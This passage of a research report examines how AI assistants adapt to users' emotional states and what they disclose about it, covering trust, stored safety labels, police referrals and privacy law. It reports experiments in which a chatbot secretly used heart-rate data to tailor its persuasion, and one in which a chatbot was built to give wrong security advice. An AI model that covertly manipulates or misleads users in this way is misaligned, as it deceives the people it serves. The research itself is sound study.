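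### Drift and false declarations

A declaration can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares growing emotional reliance on an assistant to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared task and gradually becomes personal. Someone who wants help with a tense email complains about a colleague, gets a sympathetic reply and comes back the next day to complain again. They never decided to use the assistant for emotional support, so they had no obvious moment to declare it.

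Shi and colleagues support this with figures from the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. Among people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The preferences of people assigned impersonal topics barely changed. These stated preferences may not match what people did afterwards. Personal conversations also slightly lowered dependence in the same trial. Some people may simply have found ChatGPT better at discussing personal matters than they expected.

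The researchers want assistants to tell users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. To do this, the assistant would have to identify when the shift happens, which is the kind of inference that declared use was supposed to avoid, and clinicians could barely agree on turn-by-turn labels in *DistressBench*. The assistant could instead ask again what the user is using it for when their messages no longer fit their earlier answer. It would sometimes ask too early or too late, but the user could correct it in a few words.

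Finally, people can lie. Someone who wants information about lethal doses can claim to be a nurse, and a 14-year-old who wants romantic roleplay can claim to be 30. How far an assistant should believe a declaration depends on what would happen if it were false. If someone falsely says they just want to chat, they get a chattier reply and nobody is harmed. But a false claim to be a nurse could help someone kill themselves, so the claim alone shouldn't unlock the information. For romantic roleplay, OpenAI falls back on age prediction, which is also a form of inference.

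An assistant can accept a request for more protection without checking it. Someone recovering from anorexia could write in their custom instructions that they never want to see calorie figures. The assistant would then leave those figures out of every chat, even if the user never mentioned the illness. If the request were false or out of date, the user could delete it. They might also delete it on a bad evening, so a developer could delay the change until the next day, much as British gambling sites make customers wait before raising a deposit limit.

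## Effects on trust and predictability

When an assistant changes its behaviour, its users may trust it less, find it harder to predict, or both. Trust means willingness to rely on the assistant, for example by following its advice or telling it about a bad week. People can trust an assistant more than it deserves, so a fall in trust is sometimes an improvement. Predictability means how well a user can foresee the assistant's response. Someone can correctly predict that ChatGPT will offer a helpline number whenever they mention death and still not want to confide in it.

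An assistant can be predictable without behaving the same way every time. Suppose it answers 80 of a user's 100 emotional messages in its usual manner and 20 more formally. A user who always expects the usual manner will be right 80% of the time. If the developer explains what triggers the formal manner, the user might be right 95% of the time, even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. Researchers could measure predictability by asking users, before each reply, which of two replies they expect. No study of adaptive assistants appears to have done this, and nearly all the evidence concerns trust or something similar.

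### Experiments that vary what people know

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to silent or announced adaptation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with 24 participants in virtual-reality headsets. Each participant held four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through the session.

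When people didn't know about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33, a gap of 1.42 points (uncertainty range 0.66 to 2.17). Once they knew, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance, and average ratings fell by about a point.

Telling participants about the sensing may have caused that fall in persuasiveness ratings, but the disclosure always came before the third conversation, so participants may instead have tired of arguing with a chatbot. Ratings dropped abruptly at that point rather than declining steadily, so tiredness is a less likely explanation. Even so, Wei and colleagues do not attribute the drop to disclosure, and they call for a study in which only some participants are told about the sensing. Persuasiveness is also an imperfect measure of trust, especially when the chatbot's job is to disagree.

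More worryingly, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without, and the study found no clear evidence that disclosure changed this. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". A general disclosure might therefore lower people's opinion of an assistant without helping them notice when it is adapting to them.

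Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same policy chatbot but randomised what people were told about it, so the differences in their responses came from what they had been told. Revealing the chatbot's hidden aim and instructions halved its influence. It did not make people significantly angrier, but they rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100 and the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. Simply labelling the chatbot as AI had no meaningful effect on either rating.

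However, the secret in that experiment was an attempt to manipulate opinion, which is much worse than a switch to a more cautious model. People who trusted the chatbot less were right to do so. They also learned the secret before the conversation, so the experiment can't show how people react when they find out afterwards.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants five cybersecurity tasks and, for the last two, silently switched all of them to a chatbot trained to give wrong advice. At the end, the researchers explained the switch, taught the correct advice and let anyone withdraw their data. The design shows that researchers can study silent switching and debrief people properly, but it had no group that knew about the switch at the time.

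Frequent notices may mostly affect how people read individual replies. In the small trial of real-time warnings by Elangovan and colleagues, 27 of 45 users said afterwards that they were more cautious about chatbot replies, or trusted them less, even when the warnings were off. The tool had a clearer effect on how closely users examined particular replies than on their overall trust in chatbots.

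### The same words from a different source

A notice that another model wrote a reply might make the reply less comforting, even if it is well written. The closest evidence comes from experiments that label the same kind of message as human or AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive.

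The effect was modest. In one of the studies it was 0.34 standard deviations, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would rate it higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Zhao repeated that study with 272 people for a class project and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47 standard deviations (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, 2025).

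Whether a response is labelled as human or AI seems to matter less when the problem is someone else's. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled human and 3.91 when labelled AI. The effect of the label did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The actual author mattered more, as AI's advice averaged 4.02 and people's averaged 3.58. Rubin and colleagues' participants were reading about their own lives, which may be why they cared more about who was answering.

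In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same medical advice 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability when it was labelled as coming from AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no higher than advice labelled as AI alone.

All these experiments compare a person with a machine, but ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to a machine, so learning that a safety model wrote a reply doesn't take away a belief that a human cared about them. The studies show that information about a source can reduce the value of comforting words, but they don't show how much a switch between two models would reduce it. Some users might even think better of a reply from a model designed for distress.

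Research on people who use AI at work bears more directly on whether to announce a change. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants found that people who admit to using AI lose some trust. But Schilke and Reimann, who ran the experiments, found that people lose more if a third party exposes them. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission does, keeping quiet preserves more trust only when fewer than half of those affected find out. That is unlikely for a service as large as ChatGPT, where one user's discovery can reach thousands of others, as it did with the router.

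### Admitting a mistake

Announcing an adaptation also lets the assistant admit that it has misread someone, though evidence that this restores trust is weak. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error over rote or empathic ones. However, the study had no group that received no apology, so it doesn't show whether any of these apologies restores trust.

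Researchers have measured trust repair more directly in experiments with robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one set of experiments it describes, none of them fully restored trust, but the robot kept making mistakes, so trust had little time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research which found that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler attempts at repair do.

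An assistant that asks an unnecessary question about suicide has failed less obviously than a robot that drops a part. But repeated failure is a real danger for crisis detection, because most alarms can be false. A user who makes dark jokes might get the same apology every week. It would also be risky for an assistant to write "I'll go back to normal now" if a router could change the model again at the next sad remark. It would be safer to explain the misreading: "I took 'not waking up' to be about dying. Did you mean your alarm?"

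Sympathy may make things worse if the assistant doesn't fix the problem. One person interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their irritation but ignored the error that had caused it. A user who complains about a sudden change in tone could easily feel the same if the assistant says it understands their frustration but keeps the new tone.

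### When a familiar assistant changes

The largest body of evidence on sudden changes comes from users who complained. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the backlash included a campaign on X under #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

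Some of these users had relied on GPT-4o's manner when they were distressed. One wrote that it "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed", and another compared using a new model to meeting a new person. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. A steady manner may matter particularly to autistic people, many of whom find unexpected changes distressing. But the research on the campaign doesn't show how many neurodivergent users took part, or whether they reacted differently from others.

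Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the routing dispute and GPT-4o's final retirement. GPT-4o mini sorted 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts into categories. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, while in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in about 21% they opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as routing and new restrictions. These shares are provisional because Wu has not finished checking the coding and has so far published checks only for the reasons people gave.

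In February 2023, Replika, an app that provides AI companions, removed erotic roleplay without warning users, after the Italian data protection authority objected to the app. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts with mental health terms such as "I feel alone" rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

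The researchers found no similar rise in negativity at the same time the year before, or after another Replika update, so the removal almost certainly caused the reaction. The automated counts still need careful interpretation, because when De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described a struggle. Of those 34, however, 32 blamed the change in Replika. About seven weeks after the removal, the company let existing users go back to the old version.

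Posts like these can show what some people felt and why, but not how common the feeling was. Wu's study covered about one account for every 128,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The other users may have been content or indifferent, or may have left without posting. People post under #keep4o because they want to keep GPT-4o, and those who feel most strongly post most often (accounts in Wu's study averaged ten posts each). Silent adaptation adds a further problem, because people can't complain about a change they never notice.

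### Three causes of lost trust

Suppose ChatGPT answers someone's nightly message more formally than usual, and they trust it less afterwards. They may dislike the change because they had come to depend on a familiar manner, they may resent that OpenAI didn't tell them about it, or the formal reply may have been worse. A developer could address these problems, respectively, by keeping the assistant's manner stable, announcing changes or improving the safety model. Announcing a change wouldn't help someone whose only complaint was a bad reply.

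Concealing a change in behaviour can't reduce a user's trust until the user discovers or suspects the concealment. Before then, the user can react only to the change itself and the quality of the new replies. A study that measures trust straight after an unannounced change will therefore miss the harm that concealment may do weeks later.

The table shows how well the available evidence separates the causes.

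| Evidence | What differed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment | What people knew about the same chatbot | The effect of revealing a hidden aim in advance |
| De Freitas and colleagues' experiments | Imagined updates, some better and some worse | The change itself from a colder companion |
| *Empathy Is Not What Changed* | The model, with the same messages | The quality of the reply |
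| Posts about Replika in 2023 | Behaviour, notice and quality together | None of the three |
| Posts about GPT-4o | Several events over eight months | Only the reasons people gave |

De Freitas and colleagues provide the best evidence on how users react to the change itself. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale up to 100. The average was 8.5 if the companion stayed the same and 50.6 if it became cold and rejected them. In another experiment, with 302 users, the average was 13.9 if the companion stayed the same and 21.4 if it became better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. So people may mind a change even when it is an improvement, though they mind coldness far more.

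An offer to restore the original companion reduced the average for the cold version to 39.0. Unexpectedly, the same offer raised the average for an unchanged companion from 8.5 to 16.2. The researchers suspect that it made people wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see. A developer that announces trivial changes might create the same doubt. However, participants were imagining updates to companion apps, and mourning is different from trust. The experiments also can't measure the effect of concealing an update, since every participant knew about it.

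Users complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint by sending identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, some users may have taken an unfamiliar manner for a lack of empathy. But a script can't reproduce months of conversation with one user, and the smaller models in the test were not necessarily the ones that had replaced GPT-4o in people's chats.

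The reasons users gave suggest that their complaints had more than one cause. Among the posts in Wu's study that opposed changes to the model's behaviour, 39% also objected that the alternatives were inadequate, 30% mentioned the model's manner or the quality of its replies, and 15% mentioned users' rights. Posts demanding accountability showed the reverse pattern, with 38% mentioning rights and only 6% mentioning manner or quality. Lai found something similar in August 2025, when users could plainly see that GPT-4o had been removed. Posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. People can evidently object to an imposed change even when nobody has hidden it.

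A better experiment would recruit adults who agree in advance to use an assistant whose behaviour may vary, and would exclude anyone in crisis. One group would keep the same model throughout. The others would be switched to a different model for emotional messages, one whose replies independent raters had judged equally good. Some of them would be told at each switch, some a week later, and the rest at the end of the study. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of switching models from the effect of concealing the switch, and a further group with worse replies would show how much quality matters. By Zhao's calculation, about 137 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Rubin and colleagues' study. A company such as OpenAI could easily run a study of this size, since its four-week trial with MIT had 981 participants.

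### What a preference test can miss

OpenAI found that its users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without safety summaries, which is some evidence that adaptation does not necessarily bother people. But OpenAI did not publish the number of comparisons or say whether the users knew which replies had used a summary.

A test on everyday chats can easily miss a change that affects few of them. Suppose summaries alter 1% of the replies in the test, and users dislike every altered reply. They have no preference on the other 99% and choose at random, so overall they choose the reply without a summary 50.5% of the time. It would take nearly 40,000 comparisons for that half-point difference from an even split to exceed the usual margin of error.

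A user's choice between two replies is also weak evidence of trust. People may pick the more flattering reply and rely on it too much. They may also rate one source higher but choose another, as participants did in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Comparing single replies doesn't show whether users can predict the assistant's behaviour over several weeks, or how they would feel if they learned that a note about an earlier conversation had shaped its answers. OpenAI could find out more by repeating the test only on conversations in which a summary changed the reply, including those of people wrongly marked as a risk, and by telling a random half of the participants about the summary.

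## What happens to the inferred information

If a user tells an assistant that they can't face another week, a classifier may label the conversation "suicide risk". The label is new information about the user's mental health, which they never gave to the company. No doctor made the judgement, and it may be wrong, since the user might have been quoting a song. "Emotionally dependent" is a similar label, and a user could reasonably dispute it even if every message behind it was sincere.

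If the system uses the label to choose a gentler reply and then discards it, a mistake does little lasting harm. A stored label can affect later conversations, and hackers or lawyers may get hold of it. If a reviewer reads the chat, a stranger learns what the user said. The company cannot take the information back once it has told a relative or the police.

### What the companies keep

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years with identifying details removed. If its automated systems flag a chat for breaking its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It can therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the chat, when nobody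 can check whether the score was right.

Those long periods apply to policy violations, and telling Claude about suicidal thoughts is not obviously a violation. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm gives no retention period for the results of the classifier that triggers the helpline banner. OpenAI hasn't given an exact retention period for its safety summaries.

The retention period largely determines how many people have a label at any moment. If a company labels 100,000 new people a week (an invented figure) and keeps each label for 30 days, it holds about 430,000 labels. If it keeps them for seven years, it holds about 36 million. If one in ten is wrong, the number of people with a false label rises from 43,000 to 3.6 million, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

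Flagged chats can also become training data. Anthropic's privacy policy from July 2026, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, let users opt out of training, but Anthropic would still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarises the same version, says that users control whether their conversations improve its models and doesn't mention the exception. Anthropic has a good reason to want these chats, because a classifier trained without real examples would probably make more mistakes, but the exception leaves users with less control over some of their most sensitive conversations than over the rest.

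Anthropic doesn't sell users' data, and Claude has no adverts. OpenAI began showing adverts to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026, after promising to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. To keep that promise, its system has to infer which chats are about mental health. It can discard that inference as soon as it has withheld the advert.

### Who else finds out

The table shows when each company brings in other people.

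| What happens | Trigger | Who decides | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alerts a trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Automated monitoring, then trained reviewers | A warning before the review |
| OpenAI alerts a parent | Possible acute distress on a linked teenager's account | Automated monitoring, then trained reviewers | No warning mentioned |
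| OpenAI refers a user to the police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Automated monitoring, reviewers, then a deeper investigation | No notice promised |
| Anthropic refers a user to the police | A good-faith belief that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property | Automated monitoring, then human reviewers | No notice promised |

The trusted contact feature gives users the most say. They choose the contact, who must accept the role within a week. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user doesn't get the warning, the conversation won't go to a reviewer and the contact won't hear about it. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

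The contact learns from the alert that the user discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way and that the system may have misread the conversation. The alert contains no part of the chat. This protects the user's privacy, but if the chat was about a character in a novel, a brother who gets the alert can't see that. He has to ask, as OpenAI wants him to. The help page describes no way to dispute the flag before the alert goes out, although a user who sees the warning can ring the contact first.

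Parents can't read a linked teenager's chats either. OpenAI alerts them by email, text or push notification, and shares only what it thinks they need to support the child. In outside tests, the main problem was that the alerts didn't arrive.

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". But the following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the user's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

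Anthropic does not mention alerting relatives or police when it describes its self-harm protocol. Its privacy policy would allow such an alert, since it permits disclosure to prevent serious harm to "any person", which includes the user.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no earlier figure for comparison. It hasn't committed to including these details in the safety reports it has promised to publish every six months from early 2027.

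Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a Florida case in which a former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He wrote that he would wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's system flagged the chats, reviewers read them, and the company referred the case to the FBI. Local detectives compared the logs with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, says that the referral plausibly prevented harm. That seems fair, because the texts gave the police evidence from outside the chats.

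In a more troubling case, Rijo recounts that OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised an idea himself, was answering a question or was making up a story with ChatGPT. Including the replies would disclose more of the conversation, but it would also help an innocent user.

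Companies have also been wrong not to report users. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because they found no credible and imminent planning. About eight months later, police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

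O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would refer the same account today. Users no longer have to discuss a target, a method and a time. She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

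Under the looser criteria, OpenAI would probably have reported this account to the police, though nobody knows whether that would have prevented the killings. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anybody. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, blames Parliament for leaving companies without clear rules on what to do when they detect danger.

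Besides telling the police, a company could warn the people a user appears to be targeting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. She says a safety team then reviewed the account, which included chats naming people he was targeting, but the company warned none of them.

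### Privacy and the setting of a confidence

In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported the chat, and deputies arrested her. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she later told investigators she used AI like a diary. The mention of a gun makes the reviewers' decision easy to understand. But her chat was less private than a diary, because Anthropic's systems were checking her messages as she wrote them.

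The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps to explain this mismatch. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a liver specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer the same thing, the disclosure breaks the norms of medicine.

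In its later form, the theory describes each flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions on which it is shared. When a client tells a therapist about suicidal thoughts, the therapist must keep them confidential, with exceptions that a good therapist explains at the start. When the same person tells ChatGPT, the information goes to a company that has no professional duty of confidentiality and sets the conditions in a privacy policy it can revise. The label adds another flow, in which a classifier sends the company a judgement about the user's health that the user may not know about.

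A trusted contact is easy to accept by the norms of therapy, because the user has chosen the recipient in advance and knows roughly what that person will learn. A police referral over a credible threat to kill someone also has a precedent in therapy. Since the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976, many American states have required or allowed therapists to act when a client threatens an identifiable person. Training on flagged chats after the user has opted out is harder to accept, because a therapist who used a client's worst sessions to teach students, over the client's objection, would be breaching confidentiality.

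Companies can object that they tell users their assistants aren't therapists. A user who has read the policy should expect its terms to apply. But under Nissenbaum's theory, publishing a rule isn't enough to make it acceptable, because a new flow of information is also judged by whether it serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. If people use an assistant to say what they can't say elsewhere, a published policy that frightens them into silence defeats that purpose.

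An assistant that tells no one what it has learned about a user can also leave that user in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in a ChatGPT persona called Harry while hiding the depth of her distress from her parents, best friend and therapist. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family found the chats months later. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but her mother believes it kept Rottenberg from opening up to other people. A human therapist who heard the same things could have assessed the danger and, if necessary, broken confidentiality.

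Contextual integrity doesn't settle what an assistant should have done for her, because people who use assistants haven't agreed on the norms. Only a minority of the companion users in the Elon survey were confident that their chats would stay private. The theory is more useful for identifying broken expectations than for working out what people should expect from something new.

### Health data that nobody provided

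The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A user who writes "I have depression" has plainly provided health data, but when a user asks how to share passwords, any health information comes from the system's inference.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in a case involving Meta, it added that the protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it ruled that a customer's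 order from an online pharmacy is health data even if the medicine may be for somebody else. By this reasoning, an assistant's inference that a user is at risk of suicide is health data even if the user was only quoting a song.

That leaves developers with a difficult choice of exceptions. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people who can type to a chatbot are capable. Explicit consent is another exception, but it must be as easy to withdraw as to give, and ChatGPT's safety features may use limited earlier context even when someone has turned memory off. The exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. No EU court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's crisis labels.

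Under a broad reading of the 2022 ruling, an assistant might need explicit consent before answering a request for low-salt recipes, because the request might suggest high blood pressure. That would make the assistant very frustrating to use. It would be sensible to distinguish between holding data from which someone could infer an illness and actually making and recording that inference, but the court has not drawn that distinction.

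American federal law leaves a larger gap. The main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health-care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It doesn't usually cover a company whose chatbot someone uses for emotional support. HIPAA normally protects a therapist's note that a client has "suicidal thoughts", but it usually doesn't protect the same words in a chatbot's safety summary. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

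Washington's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers, including with algorithms. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, lists health data that users "provide" directly, along with information that someone could use to infer health data. A classifier's conclusion doesn't clearly belong on that list, because the company produces it from what the user provides. The policy states that residents may be entitled to know about, see and delete their health data, but it doesn't mention correcting it.

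### What courts can demand

A court can demand chats despite a company's privacy policy. In May 2025, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Even with names removed, someone whose chat describes an unusual job, a small town and a recent bereavement could still be identifiable.

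Governments are asking for particular users' data more often. The figures below come from OpenAI's report for late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for early 2026.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 224 | 620 |
| Content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures count requests from governments, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

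Anthropic requires a valid legal order, such as a warrant, to disclose user data unless it believes that disclosure may avert imminent death or physical harm. It promises to notify users when a government requests their data, except when the law forbids it, in emergencies, or when children are at risk. One of Anthropic's reports lists seven requests to preserve data and no emergency requests.

Courts could ask for inferred labels as well as chats. In a custody dispute, a parent's lawyer might want every message in which the other parent mentioned despair, and could use a stored "suicide risk" score to find them. The score might also seem more authoritative than the messages themselves, particularly if the company has already deleted the messages.

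### Whether people confide less

The evidence that people hide distress when honesty could have consequences comes mostly from outside AI. Warner and colleagues (2011), in *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment*, studied American soldiers back from Iraq who completed the army's routine health assessment, which is linked to their names. Some also answered an anonymous survey, and rates of depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care were two to four times as high there.

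Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Most feared practical consequences, above all being put in hospital against their will, and professional confidentiality hadn't been enough to reassure them.

*It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment closer to chatbot use, in which 239 people answered personal questions from an animated character on a screen. Some believed a person was controlling it, and others believed it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly. This suggests that people may hold back once they learn that staff can read their chats, although the participants weren't in crisis and faced no risk of a call to the police.

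None of these studies measured what people tell ChatGPT or Claude before and after learning about monitoring. The effect could be small, since people often forget about notices and many are desperate to talk. But even a moderate effect would weaken detection. If a classifier catches 90% of suicidal users who speak openly, and a fifth of suicidal users stop doing so, it catches 72% of all suicidal users. Users who stop speaking openly also lose any comfort or referral the conversation might have given them.

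Keeping the monitoring secret wouldn't solve this for long, because arrests make the news. People who use AI for support also want to know the limits of their privacy, as the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found. A developer can reduce the fear more honestly by explaining exactly what does and doesn't lead to an alert. Someone who knows that ChatGPT won't send the police over suicidal thoughts may speak more freely than someone who has only heard about the arrests.

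### Limiting the harm

Deleting labels quickly is the simplest protection. A safety summary has to last a few days to connect a user's despair on Sunday with their question about passwords on Wednesday, but that doesn't justify keeping it for years. A preservation order can still require a developer to keep labels it would otherwise delete, and quick deletion makes mistakes harder to investigate. A developer could keep a small sample, with users' consent, to measure errors and delete the rest.

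Much research doesn't require labelling named people. For its studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic had software sort and summarise conversations so that researchers saw patterns across many users instead of individual chats. Such analysis can show how common emotional conversations are, but it can't help someone in immediate danger, so a company still needs a separate system for emergencies.

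A classifier could also run on the user's own phone. Apple already does something similar with children's messages, where the device detects nude images without sending the result to Apple. A phone could recognise a suicidal message and show a helpline banner without sending the label to the company. If the assistant ran on the company's servers, the company would still receive the chat, so the privacy gain would be modest. The phone could also text a trusted contact, but more of those alerts would be false without a human reviewer. People could also study the classifier on their own devices and learn how to evade it.

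A developer can at least keep a reliable record of each time its staff read a chat. For some organisations that use its most powerful models, Anthropic logs all human access in a form that reviewers can't alter. Ordinary users need such a log more, since they have no IT department to look after their interests. A developer could show them the entry a few weeks later, once any emergency had passed.

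Finally, users could have a right to see and correct what a system has inferred about them. OpenAI lets people appeal against a ban, but it describes no way to appeal against a safety summary. The GDPR already gives people in the EU a right to see their personal data, correct inaccuracies and add a statement to an incomplete record. If a summary records talk about a film as suicidal thoughts, the user can correct the factual error, but a label such as "high risk" is a prediction and is harder to prove wrong.

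Letting users delete such a prediction immediately would be risky, because someone planning suicide might delete it to avoid attention. It is much safer to let them add an explanation, such as "I was talking about a film", as long as the assistant and any reviewer see it beside the prediction. The page would need its own password, since a violent partner who picks up an unlocked phone could otherwise open the page and learn that the user has been asking for help.

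## What the law requires

No American state or EU law appears to directly settle whether an assistant may change its behaviour according to the use it infers. But some recent state laws require certain chatbots to detect suicidal users and disclose that they are AI, and others forbid companies from offering AI as a therapist. Many of these laws concern "companion" chatbots, so the developer of a general-purpose assistant first has to work out whether the laws cover its product.

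### The duty to detect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition depends mainly on what the product can do. ChatGPT very probably qualifies, because it can remember people between chats and keep up a chosen personality, and many people already use it for company.

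Calling ChatGPT a productivity tool would not exempt it from SB 243. The law excludes a bot that people use "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and someone who chats to ChatGPT every night for company is using it for something else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also concludes that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it counts as a companion.

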